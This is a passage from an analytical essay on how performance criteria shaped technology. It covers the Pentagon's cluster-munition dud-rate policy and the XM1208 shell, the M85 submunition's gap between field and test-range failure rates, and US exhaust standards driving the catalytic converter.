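In his memorandum, Shanahan blamed a more dangerous world and "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems". The second reason is striking because the Pentagon proposes its own budget. In Kleit's model, a company invests too little because it hopes the government will relax the rule. Here, the Pentagon was the buyer and user as well as the rule-maker, and it could relax the rule without an outside agency's permission, though Congress had a say in the funding.

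The criterion for buying new weapons survived in a looser form. A new cluster munition now has to satisfy only one of three conditions:

- No more than 1 percent of its submunitions fail to detonate once the carrier has properly released them.
- Each submunition has four design features: an internal power source that it needs to arm and explode, an electronic self-destruct mechanism, a component that runs out and disables it within 15 minutes of failing, and protection against handling setting it off if it never armed.
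- The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not prohibit it.

The first condition is in one respect stricter than the 2008 wording, which counted duds "after arming" and so arguably excluded submunitions that never armed. But the second condition lets the Pentagon buy a weapon without showing any particular dud rate. An electronics supplier might welcome this, since it is easier to guarantee that a feature is present than to guarantee performance in every kind of soil.

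In 2019 the Congressional Research Service asked whether, without a deadline, funding for replacements would slow and industry would lose interest. The Army kept funding replacements, spending $27.5 million on its artillery replacement program from 2018 to 2020 and requesting $41 million for 2021, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020). It also committed $245 million to 3,379 BONUS shells, about $72,500 each. This suggests that the limit on new weapons affected spending more than the deadline did, although we can't know how much the Army would have spent if the deadline had stayed.

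### From the M999 to the XM1208

*Army Successfully Conducts First Cannon Delivered Area Effects Munition Test* (Dawoud, 2024) reports that the U.S. Army chose two shells in 2018. The XM1180 is for use against heavily armored vehicles, and the XM1208 is for use against people and light vehicles. The XM1208 is the American name for the Israeli M999, which IMI developed after Israel's use of cluster weapons in Lebanon in 2006 drew international criticism. IMI promised that the shell would do less harm to civilians.

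Each shell releases nine submunitions. They explode about 1.5 meters above the ground and throw out around 1,200 tungsten fragments. Army Times reports that the proximity fuze has four backups: one that works on impact, one pyrotechnic and two electronic. ARDEC had set out the same approach, using independent fuzes, for its own designs.

In September 2025 the Army awarded a contract for the shell to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The federal record in HigherGov's *W15QKN25D0031* shows $210.5 million committed, a ceiling of $829.1 million and no competing bidder. Most of the work so far is in Israel, but the contract also covers "Americanization" of the technical drawings, which would help American factories make the shell. The Army has since surveyed companies that could produce up to 30,000 a year. For comparison, the United States was making about 40,000 artillery shells of all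 kinds each month.

The designers aimed for a dud rate below 1 percent. When The Intercept asked about the actual rate, an Army spokesperson answered that the shell had passed all required tests, "including compliance with the DoD Cluster Munition Policy". Under the 2017 rules, a shell with the four design features complies whatever its dud rate, so compliance does not show that the rate is below 1 percent. It may well be, but the Army has not published the figures that would show it. There is also no public data on the shell's failure rate in use, although Open Source Munitions Portal's *OSMP1783* (2025) identifies remnants of an M999 in photographs from Lebanon.

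The smaller number of submunitions makes the shell safer even if the fuzes fail more often than intended. At a 1 percent dud rate, 100 XM1208 shells would leave nine duds. At 10 percent, roughly the rate that researchers found for the earlier Israeli submunition in Lebanon, they would leave 90. A hundred of the old 72-grenade shells would leave between 144 and about 1,000. But the American criterion is based only on the dud rate, so a DPICM-XL shell with 60 submunitions and a 1 percent dud rate would pass just as easily as the XM1208, while leaving almost seven times as many duds. These comparisons assume that gunners fire the same number of shells, but they might need more or fewer of the new ones to hit the same target.

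### Would the XM1208 satisfy the treaty?

The shell carries nine submunitions, just within the treaty's limit of fewer than ten. Its electronic backup fuzes probably meet the self-destruction requirement, but public descriptions don't show whether it has the required self-deactivating feature.

Nine submunitions of more than 4 kilograms each would almost certainly be too heavy for a shell the size of the three legal ones in Jenzen-Jones's comparison. The submunitions would weigh over 36 kilograms together, and those shells weigh 45 to 47 kilograms in total. That would leave only about 10 kilograms for the steel body, the fuze and everything else. SADARM, which has the heaviest load of the three, carries about 27 kilograms of submunitions.

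The M999 also appears to fail the detection requirement. A proximity fuze detonates each submunition at a set height above the ground, spraying the area with fragments whether or not anyone is there. Nothing in the Army's description suggests that a submunition can detect a single target. In 2020, Cluster Munition Monitor said it needed more information to judge the M999. Later details about how the submunition works make it very unlikely that the weapon qualifies.

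The conditional rule, not the treaty's exemption, therefore led to the XM1208. The army of a country in the treaty could buy BONUS to attack vehicles, but it could not legally buy the XM1208 to attack infantry across an area.

### Companies that left

The treaty also affected producers in countries that had not joined it. Elbit bought IMI at the end of 2018 and announced that it would stop making cluster munitions. The Intercept attributes the decision to a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the treaty. Campaigners had encouraged such pressure by arguing that the treaty's ban on assisting production also covers investment. Lockheed Martin said in 2020 that it did not develop or produce cluster munitions as the treaty defines them. By February 2026 no American company had made cluster munitions for a decade, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group that published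 a joint statement against the Tomer deal.

The M999 continued after Elbit's decision because it moved to Tomer, an owner that investors could not pressure. The Israeli government had set up Tomer in 2018 with no restriction on cluster munitions. According to Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 findings that Mines Action Canada published, Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but Israel later resumed production under the American contract. Elbit may not have fully stopped either, since a 2024 Army publication still listed it as a production partner for the XM1208.

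The treaty had more effect on its members. *Humanitarian Arms Control I* counts 18 countries that have stopped producing cluster munitions, all members except Argentina, and members have destroyed 178.5 million submunitions. The treaty clearly changed what Britain, France and the Netherlands did, since they had argued against a full ban until the end and then gave up weapons they had recently bought. Some of the other countries might have stopped production anyway.

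Production continued outside the treaty. The same course listed 16 countries as producers in 2024. According to Humanity & Inclusion, the 2026 Monitor lists 18 that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, with Myanmar and Ukraine added.

### Was it the war in Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 greatly increased demand for artillery shells, and both sides have used cluster munitions heavily. This might suggest that the war, rather than the 1 percent criterion, led to the XM1208.

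The war in Ukraine can't explain the design, because the work started too early. ARDEC was working on replacements by 2010, the Army planned to test the M999 in 2017, and it selected the XM1208 in 2018. The war better explains the size of the order. The Army signed the contract three and a half years after the invasion, and used recently loosened rules for contracts involving Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel to avoid competition. The plan for 30,000 shells a year also came after it became clear during the war how slowly Western factories could make shells.

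Military planners already had other reasons to want such a shell. Burke's 2017 article discusses large formations of enemy armor and war with a near-equal opponent, and Shanahan defended the old stock partly by pointing to North Korea. The Army also disliked duds for its own reasons. Two officers who fought in Iraq in 2003 recalled that their division used twice as many ordinary high-explosive shells once it reached the Baghdad area, because it worried about leaving duds. Some work on better fuzes would probably have happened without any rule.

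Still, demand for firepower alone doesn't explain why the Army chose nine submunitions with five fuzes each over dozens of cheap grenades. Mark Cancian, a defense analyst, told Defense News that the main difficulty was getting the dud rate below 1 percent "at an acceptable fiscal and weight cost". An army under no pressure to reach that figure could have bought more grenades for the same money. Budget documents described BONUS as a way to cover gaps left by "the loss of DPICM", a loss that the policy had threatened. Most plausibly, military demand created the market for an area weapon, the criterion shaped what the Army would accept, and the war enlarged the order. But the criterion did not prompt the M999, which IMI developed in response to events in Lebanon.

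In the short term, the war in Ukraine undermined the criterion. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). These came from the old stock that Gates's policy would have made unusable. A better design existed, but it made little difference when Ukraine needed shells quickly because nobody had yet produced it in quantity.

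The war also weakened the categorical ban. On March 6, 2025, Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first country to leave the treaty. (The Intercept wrongly gives the year as 2014.) At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. The Pentagon had dropped its own deadline with just a memorandum from its deputy secretary.

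## When test results do not predict use: the M85 submunition

In its notice of withdrawal from the treaty, Lithuania cited "significant advancements in the technology and precision of cluster munitions", including self-destruct features. Supporters of an Israeli submunition, the M85, had made much the same argument before the treaty existed. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared how often the submunition failed on a Norwegian test range and in southern Lebanon. King is a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defense research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that clears mines. Norway's foreign ministry, which had started the talks on a ban, paid for the study.

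IMI designed the M85 to fix the high failure rates of American DPICM. The M85 weighs just under 300 grams, and each shell that carried it in Lebanon held 49. As in the American grenades, a ribbon helps to arm it in the air. In the M85, it frees a metal slide that lines up the detonator with the firing pin. Arming also lights a slow-burning fuse, which should set off the detonator a few seconds after landing if the impact does not.

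Many governments and manufacturers regarded the M85 as the most reliable submunition of its type. Britain proposed a treaty banning only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism, which would have left the M85 legal.

### One test, two dud rates

In February 2007, IMI told an Australian Senate committee that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, and contrasted this with rates of 20 to 40 percent for American submunitions. The comparison was misleading because IMI's rate counted only duds that had armed themselves and then failed to explode, while the American figures evidently covered all duds. In an example from King and colleagues, a trial of 5,000 submunitions leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, so the failure rate is 7 percent but the hazardous dud rate is only 0.7 percent.

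Norway had good reason to want a reliable estimate of the M85's dud rate. It owned 53,000 cluster shells, which made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition, and in 2004 it had told other governments that it would not accept a dud rate above 1 percent in any climate or terrain. The news media then reported dud rates of 2.3 percent for British M85s tested on a Norwegian range and 2.04 percent for Norway's own M85s, and the defense minister ordered new tests.

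In the autumn of 2006, the army fired 192 shells onto a field of sand and gravel at Hjerkinn, a firing range in the mountains. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and position of each explosion.

| Propellant charge | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Higher | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Both | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

The M85 met the 1 percent limit at the lower charge and exceeded it at the higher one. The army fired twice as many shells at the lower charge, which reduced the average. With equal numbers at each charge, the average would have been 1.2 percent. Britain's defense ministry had gone further by combining its 2.3 percent result with a 0.74 percent result from acceptance tests and reporting 1.9 percent.

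Only nine of the 104 duds were armed, so the hazardous dud rate was about 0.1 percent, close to IMI's figure of 0.06 percent. The test results narrowly failed Norway's criterion, but they would have easily met one that Germany proposed in 2007, which limited "dangerous" duds to 1 percent and ignored unarmed ones. They would also have met the American rule of 2008, which counted duds "after arming", if that rule was read leniently.

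### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. Most were older American types, but some were M85s. Israel did not release data on its strikes, so King and colleagues had to work out from debris how many M85s had landed at each site.

A shell that opens in the air leaves an empty casing, a base unit and a metal plate on the ground, and often a crater where the casing fell. From these remains, the researchers estimated how many shells had opened over a site and multiplied by 49. A specially trained team searched the surface and the top 20 centimeters of soil for duds, photographing each one and recording its position. The researchers also counted duds that others had already removed if they could establish where these had been. They had enough evidence at three sites to calculate a rate:

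| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, that makes 42 duds from 392 submunitions, or 10.7 percent.

The researchers estimated the dud rates cautiously. They assumed that four shells had been fired at the first site, although they thought three more likely. Assuming three would have raised the site's rate to about 13 percent. At the third site they left out 43 duds from three shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Including these duds, which were as dangerous to the people living there as the others, would have doubled the site's rate to 25 percent.

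At three more sites, the team could not count the shells but could still rule out a dud rate near 1 percent. At one of them, about 20 duds lay in an area 50 meters square. At a 1 percent rate, Israel would have had to hit that spot with about 40 shells to leave that many.

The sample included only eight shells at the three main sites. It also came from a list of places where people had reported duds, so a shell that left none could not be in the sample. This bias is slight if the true rate was about 10 percent everywhere, since fewer than one shell in 100 would then leave no duds. It could be larger if the rate varied a lot from strike to strike. The Mines Advisory Group, another clearance organization, estimated only 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site, though it expected a full search to find more duds. King and colleagues were not trying to calculate an average for all of Lebanon, and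 their 10 percent is weak evidence of what that average was.

The evidence that the M85 failed far more than 1 percent of the time at these sites is strong, although some people objected that nobody could estimate a failure rate without Israel's own figures. Missing a shell would have changed the estimate for a site. If the six duds at the third site had come from two shells, the rate there would have been 6 percent. But for the overall rate to be 1 percent, the 42 duds would have to have come from about 86 shells instead of eight, and the researchers could hardly have overlooked that many.

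Earlier signs of a higher failure rate came from Iraq, where British forces fired 2,098 shells containing M85s in 2003. Their commanders assumed that 0.74 percent would fail. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 percent, but nobody kept systematic records.

### Why the range and the battlefield differed

The difference between test results and use arose inside the shell, where the submunitions are stacked with the fuze of one in the hollow base of the next. As the spinning shell throws them out, one can crush its neighbor's fuze and jam the slide, which stops the neighbor from arming. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster and increases the strain. In Norway, the dud rate rose when shells were spinning more than about 160 times a second as they opened. Norway's guns could fire the shells at up to 791 meters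 a second. Israel had guns with longer barrels that could reach 930 meters a second, which the researchers estimated would spin the shells more than 200 times a second. They did not know which charges Israel had used.

The gravel at Hjerkinn also made weaknesses in the self-destruct device hard to detect. The impact fuze nearly always works on hard, level ground, so the backup is rarely needed. It caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions and failed in the nine armed duds, so the largest trial Norway had ever held tested the device just 35 times. It worked in about three-quarters of those cases. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11. More impact fuzes fail on soft or overgrown ground, so the dud rate there would depend far more on the device and its defects.

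The backup also depended on the parts it was supposed to back up, as in the American fuzes that ARDEC criticized. It could work only if the submunition had armed, and it used the same detonator as the impact fuze. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either system was ready to work.

In combat, tired gun crews can set a fuze incorrectly, and the submunitions' ribbons can catch in trees. Norway tested for snagging in 1999 by planting spruces on the range, and no submunitions got stuck, but in Lebanon many caught in olive trees. The researchers say the angle at which a shell falls should make no difference.

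These differences do not fully explain the result, because conditions in Lebanon were good. The ground was mostly hard and lightly vegetated, the weather was fine, and the Israeli crews were firing from home territory and were not being shelled. King and colleagues thought age was unlikely to matter much, although the M85s they saw in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the ones Norway tested.

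The researchers' own figures give some reason to doubt this. About half of the duds from shells that opened normally in Lebanon were armed, compared with fewer than one in ten in Norway. Unarmed duds rose from about 1 percent of submunitions in Norway to 5 percent in Lebanon, while armed duds rose fiftyfold, from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. A jammed slide can't explain the armed duds, because it prevents arming. Aging detonators and delay fuses could explain them, and so could a bad production batch or softer landings than the researchers assumed. If age was the main cause, even a perfectly realistic test of new ammunition would have missed the problem.

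### "Harmless" duds in cement mixers

Counting only armed duds makes sense if unarmed ones are safe. Norway's defense research institute believed they were, and designed handling trials that it expected to confirm this.

To imitate rough handling and transport, testers tumbled 93 unarmed M85 duds and 40 duds of a German type in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes. Eighteen of the M85s and 14 of the German duds exploded, destroying 32 mixers. When testers dropped duds from 12 meters onto a steel floor, 2.4 percent of the M85s exploded. They also found that one light hammer blow could arm an inert M85, although IMI had said that a safety mechanism prevented accidental arming by hand.

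The trials show that the definition left out a real danger. Of the duds from the 2006 firings, it would have counted the nine armed M85s but not the 18 that later exploded in the cement mixers. The trials don't measure how likely a dud is to kill someone who finds it, because half an hour in a mixer is much rougher than a child picking up a dud, and the drop trial suggests that most unarmed duds don't explode when knocked once.

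### Forty thousand duds at 1 percent

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the study, calculates that if only 1 percent of the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon had failed, they would have left roughly 40,000 duds. The mine action center there thought about 25 percent had failed, which would mean about a million duds. A 1 percent failure rate would have prevented 96 percent of the contamination, but farmers would still have had tens of thousands of live explosives in their fields.

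Defenders of cluster munitions point out that all weapons leave some duds. Norwegian People's Aid answers by comparing two versions of an American missile, ATACMS, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. At a 10 percent failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, while 500 of the cluster version would leave 47,500. An army might need more single-warhead missiles to cover the same area, but it would have to fire 950 times as many to leave the same number of duds.

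A low official dud rate may also encourage careless use. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the M85's promised reliability "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using it less carefully. This is one organization's judgment, but if it is right, the test result added to the danger.

### Why the treaty has no dud rate

King and colleagues also argued that nobody could enforce a limit on dud rates. A trial of 10,000 submunitions shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent only if no more than 83 are duds. To show that the rate is below 0.06 percent, no more than one can be a dud. Trials of that size are expensive, and their results apply only to the ground, weather and charges that the tester chose. Most governments and manufacturers keep those details secret. A treaty with a dud limit would need common test rules and outside monitoring, which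 the researchers thought few producers would accept.

The study came out in December 2007, five months before the final negotiations in Dublin. Negotiators there refused to exempt weapons just because they had a low dud rate or a self-destruct device.

Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, says the M85 study informed the negotiations. Østern co-wrote that study and is a campaigner for the ban, but the claim is plausible because the study discredited the weapon that supporters of an exemption had cited as proof. There were other influences too. Austria and Norway had already suspended use of their M85s, and some governments objected to cluster munitions mainly because of the wide area they hit, which a better fuze does not change.

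The decision also meant that good test results were no longer enough to keep the M85. According to Østern, low failure rates in manufacturers' tests had persuaded Norway and many other countries to buy it. The treaty required members to destroy it. Denmark finished destroying 42,181 shells containing M85s in March 2014, according to a presentation by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025).

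### Is there field data on newer shells?

Norwegian People's Aid re-released the study unchanged in September 2025 in response to Lithuania's withdrawal. It argues that no cluster munition now on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions, and it rejects the idea that any submunition could achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. A study of one design can't establish either claim, because other designs may not share its weaknesses. The M85's backup shared its detonator and arming steps with the main fuze, a weakness that designers of newer weapons such as the XM1208 have tried to remove.

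Norwegian People's Aid commissioned a newer technical study and presented it to treaty members in September 2026. The study found no clear evidence that technology has overcome the fundamental humanitarian problems, according to the organization's *Landmines* (2026). This casts doubt on Lithuania's claim, but it doesn't show that newer weapons fail as often as the M85.

Combat failure rates for the XM1208 and the M999 could help settle the matter, but none are public. Østern says that armed forces and manufacturers never investigate how often their weapons fail in combat, which leaves the work to clearance organizations. They would need to examine more shells than King and colleagues did, because each M999 carries only nine submunitions. To show with 95 percent confidence that the M999's dud rate is below 1 percent, a team would have to account for every submunition from at least 34 shells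 and find no duds.

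## Standards set beyond existing technology: car exhaust in the United States

Unlike the Pentagon, which tested its own cluster munitions and could drop its own deadline, carmakers have to satisfy an outside agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that a new model meets limits on pollution per mile before the company may sell it in the United States (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023, *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*). The limits are therefore a conditional permission.

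In the official test, a car runs for about 30 minutes on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, following a schedule that sets its speed for each second. The EPA or the manufacturer then scales up the result to account for wear over the car's useful life, which under the early rules meant 50,000 miles or five years. Manufacturers later test samples of cars already on the road, and the EPA can order a recall if these exceed the limits. Because recalls are expensive, manufacturers leave a margin for error. Jacobsen and colleagues found that new vehicles emitted about half as much as the standards allowed.

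### Who has to show that a device exists?

In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County official wanted to require pollution controls on cars. The county's lawyers replied that the county could not require them until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). California kept a version of this principle in a 1963 law, which let the state require exhaust controls once it certified that practical, affordable devices existed.

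Such a law gives carmakers a reason not to find a device and outside suppliers a reason to produce one. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history of the catalytic converter written for the US Department of Transportation, describes what happened in California in 1964. In March, the carmakers told the state that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June, the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of chemical and parts companies. In August, the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models with devices of their own. They mostly retuned their engines, and none used a converter.

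The suppliers had shown that the carmakers' excuse was false, but they won no business by doing so. A catalyst company deciding in 1965 whether to continue its research would have had reason to doubt that proving its product worked was enough to win sales.

### The 1970 Act and its deadlines

The Clean Air Act of 1970 removed the need for proof that the technology to meet a standard already existed. Its chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The Act set limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide about 90 percent below those for 1970 cars, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides. Carmakers could use any technology they liked.

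The table gives the limits for cars in grams per mile, from Dexter and from Jacobsen and colleagues.

| Pollutant | Limit for 1970 models | Limit in the Act | First model year required by the Act | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Congress was asking for a practical version of a known technology, not a new scientific discovery. Industry researchers had concluded in 1957 that catalytic converters were the most promising way to clean exhaust, though they warned readers not to expect them soon. Nobody yet had a converter that was cheap enough for every car and would last 50,000 miles. Lead in gasoline coats the catalyst and stops it working, so converters also needed a national supply of unleaded fuel.

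The Act allowed the EPA to postpone the limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and still could not meet them. Five companies had applied by early 1972. At the hearings that spring, they said the technology was not ready for mass production.

Engelhard, a metals company that made catalysts, contradicted them. It said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later that year it reported success over the full 50,000. Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, objected that the tests had used lead-free gasoline and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard told the EPA this was punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons.

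The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to postpone the final limits in 1972, but a federal court ordered new hearings, and in April 1973 he gave carmakers an extra year. Time reported that Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, called the decision "capitulation to the domestic auto industry". But Ruckelshaus also set interim limits for 1975 that roughly halved the existing ones for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, so carmakers still had to invest. He chose the interim limits to encourage the use of converters.

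In 1975 the EPA delayed the standards by another year because of fears that converters would emit dangerous sulfates, but they never did. In 1977 Congress delayed the standards again with a new schedule and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile, starting in 1981.

### Why carmakers invested despite the delays

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare exhaust limits with car safety rules from the same period and argue that how regulators carry out such policies strongly affects the technology. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarize an earlier version of the argument. The federal safety agency ordered carmakers to install automatic protection, such as airbags, in front seats by July 1973, but it could postpone its own standard. The EPA needed an act of Congress for any delay beyond its one-year extensions,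 so carmakers found it harder to fight than the safety agency.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that this treats airbags and catalysts as equally ready, and overlooks how much work carmakers and suppliers still had to do to turn a component into a reliable system. The objection is reasonable, because a comparison of two technologies cannot separate the effect of the regulator's credibility from that of the task's difficulty. The EPA's threat was also not absolute. Congress did give way, but carmakers could not know in 1972 how far it would, and Kleit's model of regulatory relief suggests that even moderate doubt about relief can sustain most of the investment.

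The carmakers also found it hard to coordinate in holding back technology. From 1969, a legal settlement with the government barred them from sharing research on emission controls, as Vinsel notes in *Establishing the State of the Art*. In Puller's model, coordination of this kind makes it profitable for an industry to hide what it can do.

In 1973, Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at the 1974 level for several years. General Motors undermined their case by testifying that converters were ready for its 1975 cars and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. General Motors had already spent heavily on the converters, about $215 million by one observer's estimate. Honda had also built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Ford and Chrysler had bought licenses to make it, so it was difficult for them to call the limits impossible.

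### From two pollutants to three

No new American cars had catalytic converters in model year 1974. In 1975, about 81 percent had an oxidation catalyst, according to the National Research Council. In these converters, exhaust flows over a small amount of precious metal, which helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. The metal is not used up. Engineers had previously met the limits by adjusting the engine in ways that wasted fuel and made cars drive worse. Because the converter removed pollutants from the exhaust, they could retune the engine to run more efficiently.

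The oxidation catalyst did not remove nitrogen oxides. A three-way catalyst, which contains rhodium as well as platinum or palladium, can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns close to 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. The catalyst stops removing nitrogen oxides effectively if there is more air, and leaves too much of the other two pollutants if there is more fuel. An ordinary carburetor could not keep the mixture within such a narrow range.

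The solution was a feedback loop in which a sensor measures oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer uses the reading to adjust the fuel supply continuously. Bosch, a German parts maker, developed the sensor and the fuel injection, Engelhard developed the catalyst, and the Swedish carmakers Volvo and Saab put them into cars.

In early 1975, a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter just "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California published results from four Volvos. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, their emissions per mile were 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, all below the limits in the 1970 Act. They also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Congress was then debating whether to postpone the limits until 1985.

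American carmakers had some fair criticisms of the three-way converter. Its oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, rhodium was scarce, and nobody had shown that the system would work on larger engines. Ford and General Motors still began selling cars with the converters in California in the 1978 model year. By 1981, 69 percent of new cars in the country had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both.

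### Who had most to gain

Dexter concludes that companies outside the car industry developed the core technology, even though Ford and General Motors had invested heavily in converters. Incentives help explain this. If Congress relaxed the limits, Ford could keep selling much the same cars and save the cost of a converter. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, would lose the market, since drivers had no reason to buy converters for themselves. In the spending model, passing was worth an entire new business to a catalyst maker but little to a carmaker that expected relief.

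Volvo and Saab also hoped that better technology would defend their sales, because rising wages in Sweden and a stronger currency were making their cars expensive in America. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown in time that the three-way system was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits.

Suppliers were not the only inventors of emission controls. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) collected 2,098 successful US patent applications by firms for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. They dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of invention than the approval date.

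Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began falling in the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress prepared and passed stricter limits. To test the link between regulation and patenting, Lee and colleagues measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the control devices on each car. They compared each year's patenting with this cost in the previous year and, separately, with its average over the previous three years. Their regressions controlled for the overall number of car patents and for lasting differences between the 15 leading firms.

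Higher costs were associated with more patents among both carmakers and suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93. In 1978–81 the association was weakly negative, even though the devices were becoming more expensive. Lee and colleagues suggest that Congress's postponement of the standards in 1977 may have reduced the urgency.

Device cost is an awkward measure of strictness because it also depends on which technology firms choose. The researchers assumed that this cost did not change between 1970 and 1972, so their result for the earliest years is based on very little variation. The data also begin in the year of the Act, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Still, the two surges in patenting came when Congress acted, and a general boom in car inventions does not explain them.

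The published version of the study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), reports that the rules made American firms more inventive than foreign rivals only temporarily. The working paper does not settle whether the extra emissions research displaced other research. The patents are therefore good evidence that investment shifted toward meeting the emissions standards, but not that carmakers' total investment rose.

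### Half a century of cleaner exhaust

Patents are useful only if cars become cleaner. Jacobsen and colleagues found that new American vehicles' emissions per mile of each of the three pollutants have fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s. They estimate that the standards caused between half and all of this fall.

One of their tests compares California with the rest of the country, which limited hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide two years later. Emissions of these pollutants fell starting with the 1966 models in California and the 1968 models elsewhere. Nitrogen oxides, which neither rule covered, rose slightly. The preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.8, meaning that a limit 10 percent lower led to emissions about 8 percent lower. For hydrocarbons alone, however, the estimate was 0.22 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

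For the 1990s, they compared cars with light trucks, whose limits changed by different amounts. They used millions of inspections of vehicles that people in Colorado were already driving, as well as manufacturers' tests. The elasticity was 0.86 for used vehicles and 0.54 for new ones. This is reassuring because a rule that only improved official results should have had a smaller effect on used vehicles, not a larger one. (Some manufacturers did cheat, with software that recognized the test.)

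These two comparisons leave out the model years from 1972 to 1981, when converters arrived. The evidence for those years is that the drops in emissions closely match the dates of the limits, and that there was no other good reason to install a converter. Buyers could not see the pollutants and rarely knew how much their cars emitted. Engineers told Jacobsen and colleagues that technologies for making a car better to drive do not reduce these emissions.

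Total harm fell more slowly than emissions from new cars. Most of the pollution in a given year comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards barely affect. Stricter limits can prolong this problem by making new cars more expensive, so people keep old ones longer. Jacobsen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the benefits of the standards introduced from 2004 were 10 to 15 times their costs. Introducing those standards a year earlier would have been worth another $20 billion to $30 billion.

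### A better exhaust or a better car?

A converter is an add-on. Jacobsen and colleagues found that exhaust standards did not change basic features such as horsepower and fuel economy. Carbon dioxide emissions per mile, which depend on how much fuel a car burns, fell by only 55 percent between 1957 and 2017, mostly when fuel-economy rules tightened.

The limits may also have held back some alternatives to add-ons. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine that used 18 parts of air to one of fuel instead of the usual 15. The fuel burned more completely, which reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide inside the engine and improved mileage. But hot, efficient combustion also produces nitrogen oxides, and neither Chrysler's engine nor Honda's could meet the strictest limit on those without extra devices. Chrysler cut its plans for 1976 from 200,000 lean-burn cars to 65,000, and some industry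 observers suspected that the regulations were the main reason. The Act let manufacturers choose their technology, but its three limits together favored the converter.

Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, credits the rules with a much larger change. The three-way catalyst needed sensors and a computer, and in the 1980s and 1990s engineers used this equipment to improve combustion more generally. The car eventually became, in Johnson's words, "a computer with an engine and wheels". The rules therefore improved more than the exhaust. But Chrysler's lean-burn engine had electronic controls too, and fuel-economy rules gave carmakers another reason to adopt them. Carmakers would probably have put computers in engines anyway, though perhaps some years later.

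### A criterion that required a different car

In 1990, California required the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003. No exhaust device could meet this standard, so in practice it meant battery-powered cars. The state dropped the early quotas in 1996. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* uses the mandate as an example of regulation conflicting with innovation, because California had to scale it back when carmakers could not comply at reasonable cost.

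Catalyst makers in 1970 had a working principle and needed to turn it into a durable, cheap product. Electric cars in 1990 needed batteries that stored several times as much energy for their weight. Carmakers could not get these by adjusting an existing product, and eight years was too short a deadline to develop them.

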